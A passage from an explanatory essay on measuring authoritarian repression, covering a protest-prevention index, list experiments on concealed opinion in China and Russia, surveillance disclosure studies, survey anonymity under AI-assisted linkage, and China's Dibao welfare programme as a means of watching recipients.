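Crisis24 misses nearly all small protests, but the index needs only one flagged protest a month, and the alerts cover large protests better. They include 45% of the protests with more than 5,000 people in Santiago, Chile. The Chinese figures are more worrying because two lists with hundreds of protests each hardly overlap, so both must be missing many protests. Wherever analysts don't hear of announced protests, the index overstates how much protest the government prevents.

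Andirin and colleagues also compared the index with periods when governments are known to have banned protest. Bahrain declared martial law in March 2011 and lifted it in June. The index rose during almost exactly that period, although protests and clashes continued all year. Thailand formally ended martial law in April 2015, but the index shows prevention again in some later months of that year, and Thai observers said at the time that similar restrictions remained. In Mali, every month of the 2013 state of emergency scored 1, and the score fell to 0 in only some of the months that followed.

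They then combined seven such episodes and measured the change over the six months after repression increased. Preventiveness rose by 0.15 when they dated the increase by the formal declaration, but randomly chosen dates could produce a change of that size. It rose by 0.37, far outside the range for random dates, when they used the dates at which repression seemed to have changed in practice. Dating repression by what happened in practice makes sense, as the Thai case shows, but it takes more judgement. The researchers also chose episodes with clear evidence of prevention and set aside three ambiguous ones, in Liberia, Zambia and Sudan. The result therefore shows that the index can detect obvious prevention, but not whether it can detect less visible prevention.

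Human Rights Watch alerts provide a more independent test. They were more likely to mention prevention and related abuses, such as police deployments and internet restrictions, in months when preventiveness was high. The difference was 34% of the usual rate, with an interval from 7% to 62%. This analysis covers only months with a protest, so the index must reflect more than the absence of protest. But the main index counts a protest as anticipated even if the security alert came out that same morning, provided the alert's title described the protest as planned. Without those cases, the difference shrinks to 15% and is no longer statistically significant.

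These tests compare each country with itself at other times, so they can't show whether a country's consistently high score is accurate. An earlier version of the work, *Real-time Surveillance of Repression* by Andırın, Neggers and colleagues (2022), compares countries with one another. It reports that the index correlates strongly with experts' ratings of the freedom to protest, and in smaller samples also with citizens' views of that freedom. Changes in the index tended to come before changes in the expert ratings, which suggests it could give earlier warning than V-Dem.

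### Sanctions, export prices and rich governments

In the month after a government suppressed a protest, other countries were more likely to announce sanctions against it over human rights or democracy. Sanctions are rare, so this 79% increase over the usual rate amounts to about half a percentage point. Prevention did not predict sanctions. The estimates are imprecise, and Andirin and colleagues could not statistically rule out that suppression and prevention had the same effect in the following month. Still, the pattern fits Cuba in 2021, when the United States imposed sanctions after security forces attacked protesters in July, but not after the regime confined dissidents to their homes to stop a protest in November.

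A government that wants to avoid sanctions therefore has a reason to prefer prevention, and a rich one can more easily afford it. To test the effect of money, Andirin and colleagues used world prices for commodities such as oil and metals, because most exporting countries have little influence over them. When the prices of a country's exports rose by 10%, its government's revenue rose by about 8% within the year, while the wider economy responded only later. In monthly data from 90 non-OECD countries, the same price rise increased preventiveness by about 4.5 percentage points. The effect remained when they excluded the largest exporters and the countries where protest was rarest.

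They found no similar effect on suppression. In the yearly data, the estimated effect of commodity revenue is 0.49 on prevention (standard error 0.24) and 0.11 on suppression (standard error 0.29). The suppression estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be as large as the one on prevention. There is therefore fairly good evidence that windfalls raise measured prevention, but little evidence that they leave suppression unchanged.

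The finding matters for rich states because the same revenue can pay for clinics, faster permits and a larger security service. It also gives rulers more to lose, so living standards and protest prevention can rise together while police violence stays rare. But the estimates describe what happens within a country when prices change, and don't show that rich countries generally prevent more protest than poor ones.

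The index could also rise without the government blocking anyone. A government might spend its windfall on subsidies, as in the authoritarian bargain, and people with fewer complaints would announce fewer protests. If subsidies explained the whole effect, protests of every kind should become rarer, and controlling for the total amount of protest should leave little effect. When Andirin and colleagues added that control to their yearly analysis, the estimated effect of commodity revenue fell from 0.47 to 0.34 but remained clearly positive. Subsidies may therefore explain part of the effect, but probably not all of it.

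### Contented countries also score high

The same problem is much more serious in comparisons between countries. A country without grievances has no announced protests, so it gets the same score as one that blocks them all. Four invented states show when this happens: States A and B from the first section, State C, where fear kept most people at home, and a new State D, where nobody has a grievance. The table assumes that people in A and C announce their protests and that the protests in B succeed only because they surprise the police.

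| | People with a grievance | Attempts the state blocks | Preventiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 5% | none | 0 |
| State B | 50% | 60% | 1 |
| State C | 50% | none | 0 |
| State D | none | none | 1 |

Unlike a protest count, the index separates State A from State B. But it gives a perfect score for tolerance to State C, whose people are afraid, and the worst possible score to State D, whose people are happy. The index is evidence about *b* in the earlier formula, the chance that the state blocks an attempt, but only where *g* and *v* are high enough for people to keep trying.

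Andırın and colleagues acknowledge in the 2022 version that their method requires grievances strong enough that, without prevention, a protest would sometimes be almost certain. Many real months probably don't meet this condition. In the 2025 data, the average country had no flagged protest in 68% of months and no protest of any kind in 51%. So about three quarters of the months with the highest possible score had no recorded protest at all.

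Small countries are especially likely to score too high. If a free country has one announced protest every four months on average, at random times, about 78% of its months will have none and its average score will be 0.78. A free country with five announced protests a month would score below 0.01, though the two countries might differ only in population.

Andirin and colleagues deal with this mainly by calling the index an upper bound, so a low score shows that the government tolerates protest, but a high score shows only that it might not. They also repeat their analyses using only months with protest, or only countries with more people or more alerts. These checks make their findings about change over time more reliable, but they don't help with a country that is always quiet.

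Singapore and Jamaica, the clearest examples, both score high through most or all of the decade. The researchers accept Singapore's score, because the government strictly limits dissent, and its index dipped only for occasional organised events such as a large rally over immigration in early 2013. They reject Jamaica's score as a probable result of limited data. Both judgements seem right, but they depend on outside knowledge of each country, including US State Department reports, and someone who had only the index could not tell the two cases apart.

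More evidence could distinguish State D, where people are contented, from State B, where protest is prevented. A direct measure of private grievances would be the most useful, because State D should have few and State B many. Records of refused permits, closed squares and organisers arrested before an event would also help, since a contented country should have almost none. Researchers could also wait for something that would anger people almost anywhere, such as a sudden cut in benefits, and see whether anyone announces a protest. If nobody does, contentment becomes a less likely explanation for the lack of protest.

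The protests that do occur can also be evidence of prevention if none of them had an advance alert. In the average country, alerts flag about 46% of protest days in advance. If a country had 12 protest days in a year, each with that chance of an advance alert, the probability that none would have one is less than 0.1%. Twelve protest days without an advance alert would therefore be strong evidence that other protests were prevented, or that organisers feared prevention. With only two protest days, the probability is 29%, so a lack of alerts would mean little. Real protests come in clusters, which weakens the evidence somewhat, and the test can't be used in a country with no protests at all.

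Counting known acts of repression is a poor substitute for these tests. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (Titova, Canen et al., 2025) shows that the repression outsiders observe can fall while total repression rises. The paper models concealing repression and deterring activists as separate problems, and uses this model to estimate monthly repression in Russia from 2020 to 2025. This approach could complement the alerts, though its estimates also depend on assumptions about how governments and activists respond to each other.

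### When the government predicts better than outsiders do

An AI-run government might combine messages, travel records and purchases to predict protests that no security analyst could foresee. In the model, this first affects the opposition's secret plans. If a protest is worth 10 to the opposition and a secret plan has a 50% chance of escaping notice, planning is worthwhile when its burden is below 5. If better prediction cuts that chance to 5%, the threshold falls to 0.5 and most organisers give up. With perfect prediction nobody would plan anything, so the government would have no protests to block and no protesters to beat, and the country would look just like State D.

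The simple index would still separate this country from one that allows announced protests, because announcements are public. But a government that blocks only near-certain protests and one that blocks any remotely likely protest would both score 1 on it. The forecasting index is meant to distinguish these two governments, but it works less well as the government's information improves.

For example, suppose 100 days all look the same to outsiders. The government's system rates the chance of protest at 5% on 80 of them, 60% on ten and 90% on the other ten. It blocks protest only on days rated above its cutoff of 0.6, which are the last ten. About ten protests happen on the remaining days, so an outside forecaster would put the chance of protest at 10% on every day and estimate preventiveness at 0.9, when the true value is 0.4. Outsiders would notice that protest had become hard to predict,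 but could not tell how much of it the government had stopped.

Real systems will make errors, and *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) argues that rulers must therefore choose which kind to risk. If a system flags people readily, rulers will punish many who had planned nothing and may cause a backlash, while a system that flags fewer people will miss real threats. Suppose a country of ten million has 2,000 likely organisers, and its system catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag 1,800 organisers and about 100,000 other people. Setting it to flag fewer people might reduce the number wrongly flagged to 1,000 but miss half the organisers. The article says this is why China swings between tightening and abrupt loosening. A monthly index might detect these swings, and the people wrongly flagged could be valuable witnesses if they found out they had been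 flagged.

Better information also lets a government act against individuals without closing a whole square. Steinert (2023), in *The Impact of Domestic Surveillance on Political Imprisonment*, uses the case of East Germany to argue that surveillance reduces the number of political prisoners, because it helps the state choose its targets and turn to quieter methods. Andirin and colleagues' model doesn't cover this, since its government either blocks a protest completely or leaves it alone. An AI-run government could let an announced march go ahead but keep its 200 best organisers away by arranging travel problems or urgent appointments. The march would be small and harmless, and the country would still score 0 for prevention that month.

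## Survey experiments on hidden opinion in China and Russia

An estimate of private grievances would distinguish the contented State D from the repressive State B, but people who are afraid to march may also be afraid to tell an interviewer what they think. Political scientists try to avoid this problem with the list experiment, a survey method that estimates how many people hold a sensitive view without asking any individual to reveal it.

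### How a list experiment works

Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. People in the control group see four harmless statements and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. People in the other group do the same with a list that adds a sensitive statement, such as "I support the government". Because the groups are random, both should agree with about the same number of harmless statements, so any difference between their averages should come from the sensitive statement.

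Suppose the control group agrees with 2.10 statements on average and the other group with 2.75. The difference is 0.65, so about 65% of people support the government. If 93% said they did when asked directly, the 28-point gap suggests that more than a quarter of the population hid their real opinion.

This privacy makes the estimate much less precise. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error is

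1.96 × √(1/1000 + 1/1000) ≈ 0.09,

or about 9 percentage points either way. A direct question to the same 2,000 people would have a margin of about 1 point. Reducing the list's margin to 3 points would take about 8,500 people in each group.

The method also fails to protect people who agree with everything or nothing. Answering "five" reveals that someone supports the government, and answering "zero" reveals that they don't. Researchers therefore look for a set of harmless statements that few people would accept or reject in full.

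### How much support in China is sincere

Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, used the method to study support for the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). They surveyed about 2,000 people online in June 2020 and about 2,000 others that November, with quotas to match the census on age, gender, income and province. Respondents first said whether they agreed with three statements about Xi Jinping's leadership, the government's responsiveness and China's political system. They then saw the same statements in lists, each with three harmless ones.

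Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*, surveyed 1,602 internet users in the spring of 2018. Control respondents said how many of four groups they trusted: neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, and the police. Other respondents saw the same list with either the central government or their local government added. A separate list tested support for China's removal of the presidential term limit that March.

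The largest of these experiments was part of a face-to-face household survey in 2015. In *The shadow of social desirability bias*, Li, Lü and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 12,156 people about how many groups they trusted out of doctors, scientists, teachers and lawyers, with county or district officials as the sensitive addition. The direct question about trust in these officials comes from a different survey a year earlier, and the researchers counted a score of at least 6 out of 10 as trust.

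| Study | Opinion | Direct question | List estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter and colleagues | Supports Xi Jinping's leadership | 94% | 65–70% |
| | Government works for the people | 91% | about 65% |
| | China's system is the best they can think of | 86% | just over 50% |
| Nicholson and Huang | Trusts the central government | 90% | 77% (56–97%) |
| | Trusts the local government | 72% | 67% (46–88%) |
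| | Supports removing the term limit | 60% | 37% (18–57%) |
| Li and colleagues | Trusts county or district officials | 38% | 23% (18–28%) |

The direct figures for Carter and colleagues are from June. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals. The term-limit figures exclude people who gave a neutral answer to the direct question.

Every list estimate is lower than the corresponding direct one. Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, found the same in an earlier online survey, with gaps of 16 to 22 points on four common measures of support for the regime. Nicholson and Huang's gaps on trust are weaker evidence, because their intervals include the direct figures. Only their gap on the term limit is clearly larger than chance would produce.

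Majorities may still support the government. The lower bound of Nicholson and Huang's interval for the central government is 56%. They also argue that people who were willing to reject the end of term limits on a list would have been willing to express distrust on one, which makes the majority's trust more believable. That seems reasonable, though people may not find the two questions equally frightening.

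Carter and colleagues regard their estimates of support as upper limits. Support was lowest for the statement that implicated the leadership least, and they think this suggests that people remained cautious even on the lists. A simpler explanation is that some people like Xi more than they like the system. Support for the statements followed the same order when people were asked directly.

Their questions about protest bear on *v*, the chance that an aggrieved person tries to act. When asked directly, 64% of people said they would not join a protest against the government. Of those, only 8% gave fear of the consequences as the reason, while 92% said they supported the government's policies. On a list, nearly 40% of all respondents agreed that they would not protest because they were afraid. The increase is hard to interpret because the direct question made people choose between fear and support,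 while they could agree with both on separate lists. Much of the increase could come from people who like the government and would also be afraid to protest against it, but even then, a great deal of fear went unreported in answers to the direct question.

Direct questions can also reverse a comparison between groups. When asked directly, members of China's ethnic minorities appeared more supportive of Xi than the Han majority did, but on the lists their support was about 20 points lower. If fear explains this, the people the government represses most can look like its most loyal supporters. An official who used approval ratings to judge where an AI system was working well might then pick the places where people feared it most.

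People may hide their opinions from fellow citizens as well as from the state. Nicholson and Huang found that people who adjust their behaviour to impress others overstated their trust in the central government more than other people did. *Reputational Self-Censorship* studies the Chinese forum Zhihu, where users can hide their names from each other but not from the state, and treats hiding a name as a sign that the user fears the judgement of fellow citizens. A gap between direct and list answers therefore shows that people are hiding something, but it does not show whether they are hiding it from the state or from each other.

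Li and colleagues report the most important result for the authoritarian bargain. In the direct survey, people with health insurance or a pension were more likely to trust local officials, as one would expect if benefits won support. In the list experiment, the link disappeared. The estimate for health insurance was negative but not statistically significant, and those for pensions were close to zero. Perhaps people who receive benefits feel more pressure to sound grateful. The comparison uses two surveys with different questions, so it does not prove that benefits fail to win trust. But a government that judged its welfare system by satisfaction surveys could easily overestimate how much trust it had won.

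### Why even Fidel Castro lost support on a list

In Russia, list experiments at first suggested that people were mostly honest about supporting Vladimir Putin. For Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues' *Is Putin's popularity real?* (2017), interviewers asked about 1,600 people in January 2015, and as many again in March, how many politicians on a list they generally supported. The control list named three party leaders, Vladimir Zhirinovsky, Gennady Zyuganov and Sergei Mironov, and the other list added Putin. In January, people supported an average of 1.11 politicians on the control list and 1.92 on the list with Putin, a difference that puts his support at 81%. When asked directly, 86% said they supported him, and chance could explain the gap between the two estimates. Using Stalin, Brezhnev and Yeltsin in place of the party leaders gave an estimate of 79%.

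The same researchers repeated the experiment between 2020 and 2022, after Russia had become more repressive, and the gap was much larger. The larger gap alone did not show that Russians had become afraid. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) also reports on placebo lists, in which the added politician was someone Russians had little reason to lie about, such as the Cuban leader Fidel Castro.

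| | Direct question | List estimate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, January 2015 | 86% | 79% | 7 |
| Castro, 2015 | 60% | 51% | 9 |
| Putin, March 2021 | 63% | 44% | 19 |
| Castro, March 2021 | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| Putin, June 2022 | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| Castro, June 2022 | 54% | 40% | 14 |

The Putin figures for 2015 and 2022 come from the list of past leaders, and the one for March 2021 from a list of foreign leaders like the one used for Castro. Castro's support fell about as much as Putin's, although Russians are unlikely to have pretended to like Castro out of fear. Frye and colleagues attribute the gaps to artificial deflation, a tendency to undercount items on a list, which gets worse with longer lists. Gaps of 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro remained when they replaced the other politicians with statements about things like reading newspapers.

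Careless answers do not seem to be the cause. People who picked a number at random would average 1.5 on a list of three and 2 on a list of four, a difference of 0.5, so they would pull every estimate towards 50%. Castro's estimate in 2021 went from above 50% to well below it. Support for Pavel Grudinin, a former Communist presidential candidate, fell from 30% to 18%, moving away from 50%.

Frye and colleagues conclude that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they cannot be sure. If he was less popular, Russians would have had to be hiding their opinions of Castro and Brezhnev about as much as their opinion of Putin, while being open about Alexei Navalny, the opposition leader whom the government had just arrested. About a fifth of respondents said directly that they supported Navalny, and the list experiments gave similar figures. But if the lists undercounted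 Navalny's support, as they probably did Putin's, then some Russians were hiding their support for Navalny.

This is a serious problem for the Chinese results. Carter and colleagues corrected for people who agreed with everything or nothing, and excluding inattentive respondents did not change their findings, but their article describes no placebo list. If their lists undercounted by 14 to 22 points, as the later Castro lists did, Xi's real support would be between 79% and 92%. But the Russian figures may not apply, because the Russian interviews were face to face and the Chinese ones were online. Frye and colleagues mention an online experiment in Russia that found overcounting.

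Undercounting also cannot explain the result on fear, because it would make every item on a list look less common, and fear of protesting was far more common on the list than in the direct answers. If the Chinese lists undercounted, even more people were afraid than the 40% estimate implies. Overcounting would mean that fewer people were afraid, but also that support for the government was lower than estimated. Both findings are therefore hard to dismiss at once, unless well over half of respondents answered at random.

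Frye and colleagues still think lists are useful if researchers include placebos and ask directly about the harmless items too. A rough correction is to subtract the placebo's gap from the government's:

hidden opposition ≈ (direct − list for the government) − (direct − list for the placebo).

For Putin in June 2022, this gives 21 − 14 = 7 points, with a margin of error of about 12, so the data are compatible with no hidden opposition or with quite a lot of it.

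Changes over time are easier to measure if undercounting stays constant. Between June 2021 and June 2022, a period that included Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Putin's support rose by 15 points on both the direct question (from 69% to 84%) and the list of past leaders (from 48% to 63%). The increase was probably real, even if neither method measured the level of support correctly. A country planning to hand its benefits office to an AI system could run the same lists, with placebos, before and after the change. It would need large samples, since a 12-point margin of error would hide most realistic effects.

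### Counting the people who refuse to answer

Someone who dislikes the government but does not want to lie may simply say "don't know". A self-censorship index uses this to look for fear in ordinary surveys, which makes it much cheaper than a list experiment:

index = refusal rate on political questions − refusal rate on other questions.

"Refusal" here includes both "don't know" and no answer. If 9% of people refuse the political questions and 3% refuse the others, the index is 6 percentage points. The subtraction adjusts for people who have trouble with surveys in general.

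Researchers can calculate the index from the World Values Survey, which asks similar questions in many countries. The political questions cover confidence in the government and the state of democracy and human rights. The nonpolitical questions cover trust in people, satisfaction with life and confidence in the television industry. The average index is 2.2 points in authoritarian countries and 1.4 in full democracies. A few countries account for most of the difference. China had some of the highest scores in 2001, 2007 and 2012. Most authoritarian countries, including Singapore, Kuwait and Zimbabwe, scored about the same as democracies.

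Authoritarian countries with an elected leader scored roughly 2 to 4 points lower than those without one, but more repressive governments did not reliably score higher. This may be partly because the survey does not cover the harshest dictatorships, such as North Korea.

One interpretation is that people in most authoritarian countries are not very afraid of these questions. Even so, they might be free to criticize the government to an interviewer but not to protest against it. Zimbabwe had little unusual refusal to answer, yet the security alerts suggested that its government prevented a lot of protest in the early 2010s.

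The index can also miss fear, because refusing to praise the government may itself look suspicious. Li and colleagues compared earlier studies of China and found that richer, better-educated and urban people were less likely to refuse sensitive questions but generally more likely to give false answers. Poorer and less educated people refused more often, perhaps because they did not understand the questions. An index of refusals could therefore mistake confusion for fear and treat false answers as honest.

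*On the measurement of preference falsification using nonresponse rates* examines whether refusals to answer can serve as a proxy for false answers. Li and colleagues cite it for the point that people do not always refuse in order to hide an opinion. Baik and Shen (2025), in *Retrieving True Preference under Authoritarianism*, object that researchers rely on their own knowledge of the field to decide which questions are sensitive, without testing those decisions. They propose latent profile analysis, which groups respondents by their patterns of answers. Until such methods have a longer record, a low refusal rate is weak evidence of freedom. A sudden rise in refusals among people who used to answer would be more informative.

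### Whether support survives disclosure

People may also sincerely support a system because they do not know what it does. List experiments cannot detect this because these respondents are not hiding their opinions. Researchers can instead tell a random group of respondents how the state has used the system against its critics and see whether their support falls.

*Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (Xu, Kostka and Cao, 2022) reports a survey experiment with 750 students. Local governments in China use social credit systems to reward people they consider trustworthy and penalise others, for example by restricting their access to trains or loans. Some students read about a drunk driver punished under the system, some about a punished citizen who had criticised the government, and some about both. A control group read about neither.

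SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, reports that average support was 7.5 out of 10 and that learning about repression lowered it by 12%. That would take it to about 6.6, which is still favourable. Reading about the drunk driver made no difference, perhaps because students already knew about that side of the system. The fall was larger among students who got their information only from state media. Of 646 state media reports on social credit, 2.8% were negative, and only one contained a sentence about possible political repression.

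The University of Rhode Island's *PSC Professors examine public support for China's social credit system* (2026) describes research in which support for social credit depended on which behaviour the state monitored and how the media presented the system. In spring 2023, Chen and Zhan (2025) compared four kinds of digital monitoring for *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, using two online samples of 1,049 and 1,084 mostly young people. All participants read that surveillance helped catch criminals and control the pandemic. Some also read that the state used it to analyse citizens' daily behaviour, others that the state used it to suppress dissent, and others read both.

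The passage on dissent described cases that state media had reported. Officials had used pandemic health codes to stop people from travelling to withdraw their money from banks, and had used cameras to watch property owners who had organised to defend their rights. Respondents then rated each kind of monitoring from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support).

| Kind of monitoring | Average support | Fall after learning of both uses |
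|---|---|---|
| Cameras in public places | about 3.35 | 4% |
| Cameras in residential areas | about 3.30 | 5.4% |
| Tracking phone locations | about 2.7 | 11.6% |
| Analysing phone use, including messages | about 2.2 | 12.6% |

Support for cameras remained strong after disclosure. Support for location tracking fell to around the middle of the scale. On average, people opposed analysis of their phone use even before accounting for the effect of disclosure. A general question about "surveillance" would have hidden these differences. An AI-run government that combined cameras, phones and benefit records might be popular for the parts people could see and unpopular for the rest.

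Asking people directly for their opinions is less of a problem in these experiments than in approval ratings. If everyone overstates their support by the same amount, the error cancels when researchers compare the groups. But if reading about punished critics makes people more careful about what they say, the error does not cancel, and the real fall in support would be larger than the measured one. Respondents might also guess what the researchers hoped to find and exaggerate their disapproval. Chen and Zhan controlled for refusals to answer sensitive questions and their results hardly changed, but this is only partly reassuring because that measure can miss many false answers.

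Both experiments show that some of the approval depended on what people had not heard, but neither shows that disclosure would lead anyone to act. A student whose support drops from 7.5 to 6.6 is still a supporter, and one who turned against the system might be too frightened to say so in public. Researchers could run a similar test on an AI-run benefits office by telling respondents how it had treated claimants who organised protests, but only if someone outside the government had found out.

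### Anonymity when AI can link answers to people

All these methods depend on respondents believing that nobody will trace their answers. Chen and Zhan recruited registered users of two commercial survey platforms and paid them 5 yuan each. To pay its users, a platform normally has to identify which accounts completed the survey, even if the researchers never see a name. Chinese law requires technology companies to store user data in the country and share it with the authorities on request.

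Police officers in a southern Chinese city told Chen and Zhan in 2022 that they could obtain phone records and location data with city-level permission, but needed provincial approval for data from the messaging app WeChat. Much of the information needed to trace a survey respondent therefore already exists, and the remaining obstacles are partly administrative, though this does not show that officials have ever traced one.

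A list experiment is meant to protect people even if someone sees their answer, since "two" does not reveal which two statements they agreed with. But this works only if the observer does not know which of the harmless statements the person agrees with. Carter and colleagues criticised an earlier Chinese experiment for using statements that others could verify, such as attending a sports match every week, and preferred vaguer ones, such as being a sports fan. An AI system with access to a person's viewing history and messages could make a good guess about both kinds of statement.

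Suppose 65% of people support the government, and an AI system can guess a person's answer to each of four harmless statements with 90% accuracy. It expects one respondent to agree with two of them. The respondent's list also includes "I support the government", and the answer is "two". If the system's errors are independent, there is a 69% chance that the person really agrees with two harmless statements and so does not support the government, and a 15% chance that the person agrees with only one and does. Taking into account how common each opinion is, the probability that this person is not a supporter is

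(0.35 × 0.69) ÷ (0.35 × 0.69 + 0.65 × 0.15) ≈ 0.71.

One supposedly anonymous number has raised the probability from 35% to about 71%. The answer would not prove anything, but a government might still use it to choose whom to watch.

The survey could be damaged just as badly if people only believed that the state could do this. Frightened respondents would give the same false answers on a list as they gave to a direct question, and the gap between the two would disappear. A researcher who saw the gap shrink after an AI system arrived might conclude that people had become more sincere, when they had stopped trusting the list. A placebo would not reveal the mistake, because people would still have no reason to lie about Castro.

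Randomised response, another method of asking sensitive questions, offers better protection because it depends on a private coin toss that no database records. Each person says "yes" if the coin lands heads, and otherwise answers honestly whether they oppose the government. If 35% of people oppose it, 67.5% will say "yes", and researchers can calculate the 35% from that figure. Someone who says "yes" has a 52% chance of being an opponent, and knowing whether they like sports does not help determine whether they are one.

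The coin has to land out of sight of any camera, though, and people have to follow the instructions. Someone who supports the government may not want to say "yes" to opposing it just because the coin landed heads. If one in ten of the people who tossed heads said "no" anyway, the estimate of opposition would fall from 35% to 25%.

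## China's Dibao programme: welfare payments used to watch their recipients

The list experiment on trust in Chinese local officials suggested that benefits may make people sound loyal without winning their trust. In China's minimum income programme, known as Dibao, some payments also give officials a reason to keep visiting people they consider a political risk. Officials then use the good outcome itself as a means of control, and the government can count every such payment as a success against poverty.

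Most of what outsiders know about this comes from the political scientist Jennifer Pan's dissertation, *Buying Inertia* (2015), and the book that grew out of it, *Welfare for Autocrats* (2020).

### How a household gets Dibao

Dibao tops up a poor household's income to a minimum that each city sets. If the minimum is 400 yuan a month, a household that earns 100 yuan receives 300. The programme began while the state was making its weaker firms dismiss tens of millions of workers, many of whom protested (*China's Old Working Class*, 2022). By 2014 it supported about 19 million people in cities and 52 million in the countryside.

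The payments are small. In all 36 large cities Pan compared, the minimum was no higher than what an average household spent on food. Many people want Dibao mainly for the extras, such as cheap housing or help with heating bills, which local governments can hand out at any time and often give to only some recipients.

Applicants start at the residents' committee, a neighbourhood office with about six to twelve staff for 2,000 to 3,000 households. The committee is not formally part of the state, but its director is often the local party secretary. It assesses each applicant's income, which is hard to do when people work informally, and a higher office makes the final decision. Pan describes how a committee could treat two identical families differently, and either decision could look correct on paper. The committee could turn one family away because it takes a television as a sign of hidden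 income or counts money from relatives as earnings. It could help the other with the paperwork, tell them to move their valuables elsewhere during the review, and average out their income so that no month exceeds the limit.

Officials have a lot of room to choose who gets Dibao, because most eligible households don't receive it. Leng's *How China's 'dibao' social safety net is being used to silence dissent* cites a 2012 study by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, which found that only 20–30% of entitled households were paid. Suppose 1,000 households qualify and 250 receive Dibao. If 100 of the households that qualify worry the police and all 100 are paid, only 150 of the other 900 are, or 17%. The suspect households are then six times as likely to be paid, but an auditor who checked only the recipients would find nothing wrong, because all of them are poor enough to qualify.

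### From poverty relief to surveillance

The Chinese police monitor "targeted populations", people whom the state regards as potential troublemakers, including some former prisoners and suspected members of banned religious groups. After followers of the spiritual movement Falun Gong staged large demonstrations in 1999, the party's concern with public order spread into policies that had little to do with it. Pan calls this "seepage". Vortherms (2022), in a review of Pan's *Welfare for Autocrats*, explains that seepage turned Dibao, a programme for the poorest, into one that also helped local officials manage targeted people.

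In the city of Qingdao, for example, a man Pan calls Mr Li had recently left prison and was threatening to protest over an injury he had suffered there. The residents' committee heard about it from its block captains, mostly older women who report on their neighbours. The committee's director and a police officer visited him repeatedly, and the committee helped him get Dibao to "stabilize his mental state". In a similar neighbourhood ten minutes' walk away, where the block captains hardly knew their neighbours, a street vendor whose husband had been injured asked for Dibao and was told not to apply.

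*Repressing with Social Assistance*, a chapter of the book, calls the practice "repressive assistance" and says it works through surveillance, obligation and dependence. The payment gives officials a reason to visit recipients, who have to report on their daily lives to keep it. Recipients may also feel indebted to the person who brings it. They depend on the money because losing it would cause them hardship, but it is too little to free them for political work.

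The sociologist Massimo Introvigne retells another of Pan's cases in his review *Welfare for Autocrats*. The Zhao family of Xi'an joined a banned religious group after praying with its members for a sick relative. Mr Zhao went to jail and then to a re-education camp. His relatives stayed at home and received Dibao, and officials visited them regularly to change their beliefs. Their block captain told Pan that she wanted to "rescue" them and had offered larger benefits if they promised to stop praying. Pan also met two Falun Gong members on Dibao who were very afraid and wanted to avoid the government's attention. Both had been arrested before, so their fear may have had little to do with the payments.

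Under the authoritarian bargain, citizens in general receive benefits and give up rights, but under Dibao an official sets the terms for an individual household. In the protest formula, the money might reduce grievances (*g*), the fear of losing it might reduce people's willingness to act (*v*), and the visits might help the state block those who try to protest (*b*). Each of these would reduce protest, but only the reduction in grievances would be good.

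### Evidence that politics affects who gets paid

To find out whether Mr Li's case was typical, Pan surveyed 100 neighbourhoods in four large cities in 2013, and 97 responded. Committees said whether their Dibao recipients included any former prisoners, whom Pan used as a stand-in for people likely to cause trouble. Her team also asked residents about their block captains. If all the residents asked knew that their neighbourhood had block captains, and at least a third could give their own captain's surname, Pan counted the neighbourhood as one where captains could gather private information.

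| Estimated chance that recipients include | Well-known block captains | Little-known block captains |
|---|---|---|
| Former prisoners | 43% (20–64%) | 14% (3–34%) |
| Disabled people | 80% (57–94%) | 97% (91–100%) |

The brackets show 90% intervals. Pan estimates the gap for former prisoners at 23 points (interval 1 to 48), somewhat less than the table implies.

This evidence is suggestive but weak. Only 12 of the 78 neighbourhoods with data had any former prisoners on Dibao. Pan did not know how many former prisoners lived in each neighbourhood or how poor they were, and she estimated local incomes roughly, partly from the age of the buildings. When committees named the crime, it was nearly always drug use. Pan points out that the police also use drug detention centres for people they cannot convict in court, but some of these recipients were probably just poor people with a drug conviction.

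The timing of the extras provides separate evidence. Pan collected news reports of 2,390 extra benefits for Dibao households in 36 cities between 2008 and mid-2013, and compared their dates with the cities' annual political meetings, when officials expect petitioners and protests. She found that extras were 38% more likely before or during the meetings than after them. The difference was 52% when she left out meetings close to Chinese New Year, a traditional time for gifts. The head of a department that handles welfare told Pan that the aim was to prevent unrest and keep the masses "passive", though local leaders' desire for good publicity when delegates gather could also explain the timing. The reports show when governments gave more, but not whether the extra money went to people like Mr Li.

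### Whether the payments prevent protest

For the book, Pan combined announcements of Dibao provision with a nationally representative survey of city residents. *Repressing with Social Assistance* reports that using Dibao for security may not reduce protest and similar activity among targeted people on average, but does deter specific acts by individuals whom officials manage and monitor closely. China Books Review's *Buying time* describes the first result as a finding that people were as likely to take part in collective action where officials used Dibao for security as where they did not.

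The two results are compatible. Daily visits from a team during a political meeting can stop someone from petitioning that week, even if the person is just as likely to protest later in the year. The average may also hide an effect. Officials probably use Dibao this way where they expect the most trouble, so an ordinary level of protest there could equally mean that the payments reduced protest or that they did nothing. People under surveillance may also be reluctant to tell an interviewer that they have protested.

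The practice also seems to anger the people it passes over. In Pan's neighbourhood survey, a committee had an estimated 55% chance of naming residents' complaints as a main difficulty with Dibao where former prisoners received it, and a 20% chance where they did not. In one Zhengzhou neighbourhood, residents blocked the committee's entrance and threatened its members' families. *Triggering Backlash*, the book's next chapter, used deep learning to find social media reports of offline protests. Cities that gave more Dibao to targeted people had more protests about welfare, and their residents trusted the government less and thought it less competent. Cause and effect could run the other way, since a city with many protests has more people to placate. The smaller neighbourhood survey found no difference in whether residents thought the right people received Dibao.

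### How common the practice is

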